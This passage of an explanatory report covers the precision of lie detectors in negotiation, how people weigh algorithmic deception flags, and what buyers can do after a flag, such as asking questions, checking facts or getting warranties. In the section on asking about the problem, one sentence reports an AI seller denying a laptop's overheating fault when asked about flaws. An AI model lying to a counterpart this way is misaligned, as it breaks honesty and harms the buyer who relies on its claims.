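| Share of unflagged messages that are lies | 1.3% | 20% |

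The detector classifies 80% of messages correctly in both columns. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of truths and lies could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy and 80% precision. But if only 5% of a buyer's messages are lies, five out of six messages it flags will be truthful.

Fewer false alarms would help this buyer more than higher recall. If the detector caught every lie, precision would rise only from 17% to 21%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 30%. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%. CTRL-D, the Diplomacy detector, gets its high precision by flagging very few messages, so it misses most lies.

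False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags about 20% of honest messages and its errors are independent, an honest seller who sends 20 messages has about a 1% chance of never being flagged. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would flag 18% of such sellers at least once.

The effect is extreme when deception is very rare, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, a test with an AUC of 0.90 that catches eight of them would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. If half the people tested were guilty, at least 83% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. The council thought the polygraph could not achieve an AUC of 0.90 in practice.

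### When a flag is worth acting on

Let p be the precision, L the loss from believing a lie, and G the gain lost by doubting a true claim. A buyer who doubts a flagged claim avoids L with probability p and gives up G with probability 1 − p. On average, doubting is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)G

In the example with 5% lies, L must be more than 4.75 times G, which is the ratio of false flags to correct ones (190 ÷ 40). If half of the messages are lies, L only has to exceed a quarter of G. The National Academies' *Appendix J* applies similar reasoning to polygraph screening, using estimated costs to choose the score at which an employee counts as deceptive.

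Suppose a sound used car is worth $500 more to a buyer than its price (G), and the detector flags the seller's claim that the car is sound. If the claim is false and the repair costs $1,500, buying the car leaves the buyer $1,000 worse off (L). L is only twice G, so the buyer should buy the car despite the flag. If the repair costs $6,000, L is $5,500, or 11 times G, and the buyer should not buy it. This assumes the only choices are to buy the car or leave it.

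When 5% of messages are lies, the flag affects the buyer's decision only if L is between 4.75 and 76 times G. Below that range, the buyer should believe even a flagged claim. Above it, the buyer should doubt even an unflagged one, because 10 of the 770 unflagged messages are still false.

A buyer also needs the base rate of lying for the kind of claim the seller is making. Sellers probably lie more often about their lowest price than about a car's mileage, which the buyer can read on the dashboard. Even a rough estimate for each kind of claim would be more useful than a single rate for all messages.

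### Viewers and an algorithm judge a game show

The decision rule depends on people giving a flag the weight it deserves, but experiments suggest that many don't. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British television show Golden Balls. In the final round, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then secretly choose to split or steal a prize, which averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

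In the first experiment, 615 people watched 20 clips each and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 53.5% of the time, no better than always guessing "split", which would be right 54% of the time. Some viewers learned each contestant's choice after guessing, but they did not improve. Viewers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual accuracy.

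An algorithm trained on 302 contestants and tested on 128 others was right 65.6% of the time. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the viewers.

Besides the contestants' words, the algorithm used software measurements of their facial expressions, gaze direction, and vocal pitch and loudness. It also used each contestant's age and gender and the size of the prize. Age and prize size were two of its most important features. Older contestants stole less often, and larger prizes made stealing more likely. The algorithm would therefore rate a young contestant who meant to split as more likely to steal than an older one, even before either spoke.

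The verbal cues the algorithm used were the number of words, how positive they were, and whether the contestant explicitly promised to split. Contestants who made an unconditional promise stole less often, while those who spoke more positively stole more often. Future betrayers in Diplomacy likewise sounded more positive than their victims. The 65.6% figure does not show how well an algorithm would do with these verbal cues alone, which are all that a buyer bargaining by chat would have.

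### Flags shown before and after a clip

In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips. One group saw no flags. For the other two groups, four clips carried flags, two marking a contestant as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. Three of the four flags were correct, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not tell the viewers this. One of these groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it after the clip but before giving an estimate.

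The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. For the group without flags, the first two rows cover the clips that the algorithm would have flagged.

| Clips | No flags | Flag first | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to steal | 40.7 | 60.9 | 46.9 |
| Flagged as likely to split | 62.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| Not flagged | 55.0 | 58.1 | 55.6 |
| All clips | 54.4 | 59.2 | 55.4 |

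Viewers were more accurate when they saw the flags first, mainly because the flags made them more suspicious of contestants who went on to steal. Flags shown afterwards had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Luck probably accounts for part of the gain, because viewers who saw the flags first also did about three points better on clips without a flag.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Of the viewers who saw flags first, 71% said they had followed them at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. The viewers who saw flags first were right about only 64% of the flagged clips, but would have been right about 75% if they had followed every flag.

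A flag influences people more when they see it before they form an opinion, whether or not it is correct. If only 17% of the "steal" flags had been correct, following them as readily would have made viewers less accurate. A chat program that puts a warning above a seller's message therefore needs higher precision than one that shows the warning after the buyer has formed an opinion.

Advice can still help people after they have made a guess. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had people read transcripts of a game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person. After guessing, each reader saw an AI adviser's answer and could switch to it. The researchers selected answers from GPT-4 to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

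The best adviser made people more accurate, whether or not they knew how good it was. When people didn't know the worst adviser's accuracy, they followed it too often and were less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented this drop. Buyers using a detector in bargaining would need an estimate of its precision on messages like the ones they receive, rather than its overall accuracy.

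### When people can overrule the algorithm

A company might have a person review each verdict to try to remove false alarms. A person can notice an implausible claim that counting words would miss, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station.

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested this with 1,640 statements about plans for the coming week. Some people described their own plans, and others pretended that someone else's plans were theirs. A classifier that used word categories trained on four fifths of the statements and judged the rest. Then 586 people rated those remaining statements on a scale from truthful to deceptive. Some started from the middle of the scale and others from the classifier's score, which they could change freely or by at most 10 points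 out of 100.

| Judge | Correct overall | Lies caught | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to change the score | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could change the score freely reduced the false alarm rate from 40% to 24%, but they also let through most of the lies the classifier had caught. They judged 25% of lies and 24% of truths to be deceptive, so their accusations did almost nothing to distinguish lies from truths. Limiting changes to 10 points preserved most of the classifier's accuracy.

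Sending people only the difficult cases would not have helped either. On 180 statements for which the classifier was relatively uncertain, it was right 62% of the time, while people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time.

These judges didn't know the writers or how accurate the classifier was. A buyer who knows the car market might do better, since context helps when it gives people something to check. Knowing the algorithm's accuracy helps only partly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people received verdicts from a made-up AI with a stated accuracy of 54% or 89%. People followed the better AI more closely, but their AUC was only 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

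On a 100-point scale, people moved the AI's verdicts of deception an average of 19 points towards truthful, but moved its verdicts of truth only 5 points towards deceptive. They also moved verdicts of deception further when the AI was more confident in them. The extra room that an extreme score leaves for adjustment doesn't explain this on its own, because people's changes to verdicts of truth did not increase significantly with the AI's confidence.

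Loconte and colleagues gave each person an equal number of true and false statements, so an accurate AI's accusations were usually right. Outside an experiment, resisting accusations is often sensible because people may be used to conversations where few messages are lies.

### Who asks for a verdict?

People hesitate to accuse others even when they know half the statements are false. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had 2,040 people each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. Judges earned 50p for a correct answer and knew an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

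The researchers trained an algorithm that classified 67% of statements correctly. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the truthful statements. Half of all the statements were lies, so 63% of the flagged statements were lies. If 5% of statements were lies and the algorithm flagged lies and truthful statements at the same rates, only about 8% of the flagged statements would be lies.

The researchers divided the judges into four equal groups:

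| Group | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Everyone saw its verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Verdict available for 5p | 32% | 51% |
| Verdict offered for 5p but withheld | 23% | 48% |

About a third of the people who could ask for the algorithm's verdict did so. Those who asked tended to believe that the algorithm was better at detecting lies than they or the average person were, and that its false accusations were rare. How guilty people expected to feel about a false accusation made no detectable difference to whether they asked.

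People who asked for a verdict were much more willing to act on it. When the algorithm labeled a statement a lie, 85% of them accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who saw the verdict without asking. They don't seem to have been especially suspicious to begin with. Of the people who asked for a verdict and didn't get one, 28% accused the writer, compared with 21% of those in the same group who didn't ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

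Paying for advice may make people take it more seriously, but the results could also be explained if the people who asked for the algorithm's verdict were those who would have followed it anyway. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that if about 30% of the people who saw the verdict automatically had followed it as closely as those who asked for it, and the rest had ignored it, the accusation rate would have been close to the 30% they observed.

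They suggest that negotiations with suppliers or clients could be an early use for such algorithms. A buyer who installs a detector has chosen to see its predictions, and so may follow them as readily as the people who paid 5p. If 50 of 1,000 messages were lies and the buyer acted on 85% of this algorithm's flags, the buyer would make about 34 justified accusations and 380 false ones.

### What a buyer can do after a flag

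Some responses to a flag are useful only if it is correct, while others are useful even if the seller is probably honest. The last column of the table assumes that 17% of flags are correct.

| Response | Cost if the seller is honest | Useful at 17% precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the seller | Goodwill, and perhaps the deal | Rarely |
| Walk away | The gain from the deal | If the possible loss is very large or another deal is nearly as good |
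| Ask a direct question | A little time and perhaps some goodwill | Usually |
| Check the fact | The price of the check | If the check is cheap compared with the expected loss |
| Demand a warranty | A higher price or a refusal | If the buyer can enforce it |

A buyer who accuses the seller of lying reveals the suspicion but gets no new evidence unless the seller confesses. Walking away is easier to justify when several similar cars are for sale. If the next one is only $20 worse for the buyer, G is $20, and even an unreliable flag may be enough reason to walk away.

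Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish deception by withdrawing their trust. In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) work out when this threat would keep purely self-interested negotiators honest. In their example, each side gains 2 from a deal if both are honest. A negotiator who deceives an honest partner gains 3, but if the partner finds out, both sides gain only 1 from every later deal.

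Deceiving therefore brings an extra 1 now, but risks losing 1 in each later deal. If q is the chance of another deal after each one, the expected number of later deals is q ÷ (1 − q). With a probability d of detection, honesty is at least as profitable when dq ÷ (1 − q) ≥ 1, which simplifies to

q ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + d)

If a detector catches 80% of deceptions, the threat of losing the buyer's trust deters deception when the chance of another deal is at least 56%. This calculation ignores false alarms. If the detector also wrongly flags 20% of honest deals, an honest supplier would lose the buyer's trust after five deals on average. Cramton and Dees describe a milder strategy for unreliable evidence, in which a negotiator withdraws trust for several rounds and then returns to honest dealing. False alarms would still hurt honest suppliers, but for less time.

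### Asking about the problem

Questions are easy to ask, and their wording matters. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) had 219 people sell a used iPod by chat. The sellers knew it had twice frozen and lost all its music, and they earned 5% of the selling price. The buyer's scripted messages included one of three questions. In another experiment, 101 people played hiring managers who would earn a dollar if a candidate accepted a job at a firm with many staff complaints.

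| Type of question | Sellers who admitted the fault | Managers who admitted complaints |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as "What can you tell me about it?" | 8% | 12% |
| Assumes no problem, such as "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" | 61% | 39% |
| Assumes a problem, such as "What problems does it have?" | 89% | 100% |

Sellers thought that buyers who assumed there was a problem knew more and would press harder. Of the sellers asked the general question, 93% mentioned at least one good feature of the iPod.

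The managers rated candidates equally well whichever question they asked. In another of Minson and colleagues' experiments, however, people thought less of someone who asked assertively about an uncommon behaviour. A buyer can probably ask what repairs a ten-year-old car has needed without causing offence, but a question that assumes the seller turned back the odometer might well offend an honest one.

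In negotiation experiments, Schweitzer and Croson (*Curtailing Deception*, 1999) found that direct questions reduced omissions but might increase outright lies. A lie can still be more useful to the buyer than silence, because a definite claim such as "the transmission has never needed work" can be checked or written into the contract. An AI seller may also be less easily swayed by an assertive question. For example, the AI selling an overheating laptop denied the problem when the buyer asked about flaws.

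A buyer can ask good questions without a detector. *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends preparing a list of direct questions before talks begin. A flag from the detector may then help the buyer decide which answer to follow up.

### Checking claims and shifting the risk

Flags can be useful for choosing what to check, even when most are wrong. In the example with 5% lies, if each check reveals the truth, checking all 230 flagged messages would uncover 40 lies. Checking 230 messages at random would uncover about 12.

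A check that costs C and always reveals the truth is better than believing the claim when pL is greater than C. Suppose again that a false claim about the car would cost the buyer $1,000, and that a mechanic charges $100 for an inspection. Without a detector, the expected loss from believing the claim is 5% of $1,000, or $50, so the inspection isn't worth its price. After a flag, the expected loss is $174, so the inspection is worth paying for. It is also better than walking away, which would cost the buyer an average of $413 in lost gains.

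If the hidden repair would cost $6,000, the buyer should arrange an inspection even without a flag, since 5% of the $5,500 loss is $275. If the buyer uses the mechanic's report to decide what to offer, the inspection also avoids the mistake made by AI buyers that overpay despite an accurate alert.

Cramton and Dees point out that random checks can deter deception too. If the penalty for deceiving is ten times the seller's gain, checking one claim in ten makes the expected penalty equal to the gain. A company could check every flagged claim and a few unflagged ones, so that a supplier who learned to avoid flags would still risk being caught. This works only if a seller caught deceiving faces a penalty, and a private seller who will never meet the buyer again may face none.

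A warranty, such as a repair guarantee, covers honest mistakes as well as lies, so nobody has to decide whether the seller was lying. But the warranty itself can be a false promise. Cramton and Dees give the example of a computer manufacturer that keeps offering one while secretly planning to close. They also warn that vague terms lead to disputes. "The seller pays for any transmission repair within six months" is much clearer than "in good condition," which would be hard to enforce.

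The buyer can strengthen the seller's promise by holding back part of the payment. If the seller promises to fit new tyres that cost $350, the buyer could hold back $350 until they are on the car. An honest seller only has to wait a little longer for that money, while a seller who never meant to fit the tyres no longer saves money by breaking the promise.

This protection is harder to apply to claims about a price limit or a rival buyer. Cramton and Dees suggest that a shop could promise to refund double the difference if it later sells the same item for less, but someone selling a single used car has no later sale to compare. The buyer can ask for proof of the rival offer, though a seller may have good reasons not to share it. Otherwise the buyer can look at the alternatives, decide what the car is worth and refuse to pay more, whether or not the detector flags the claim.
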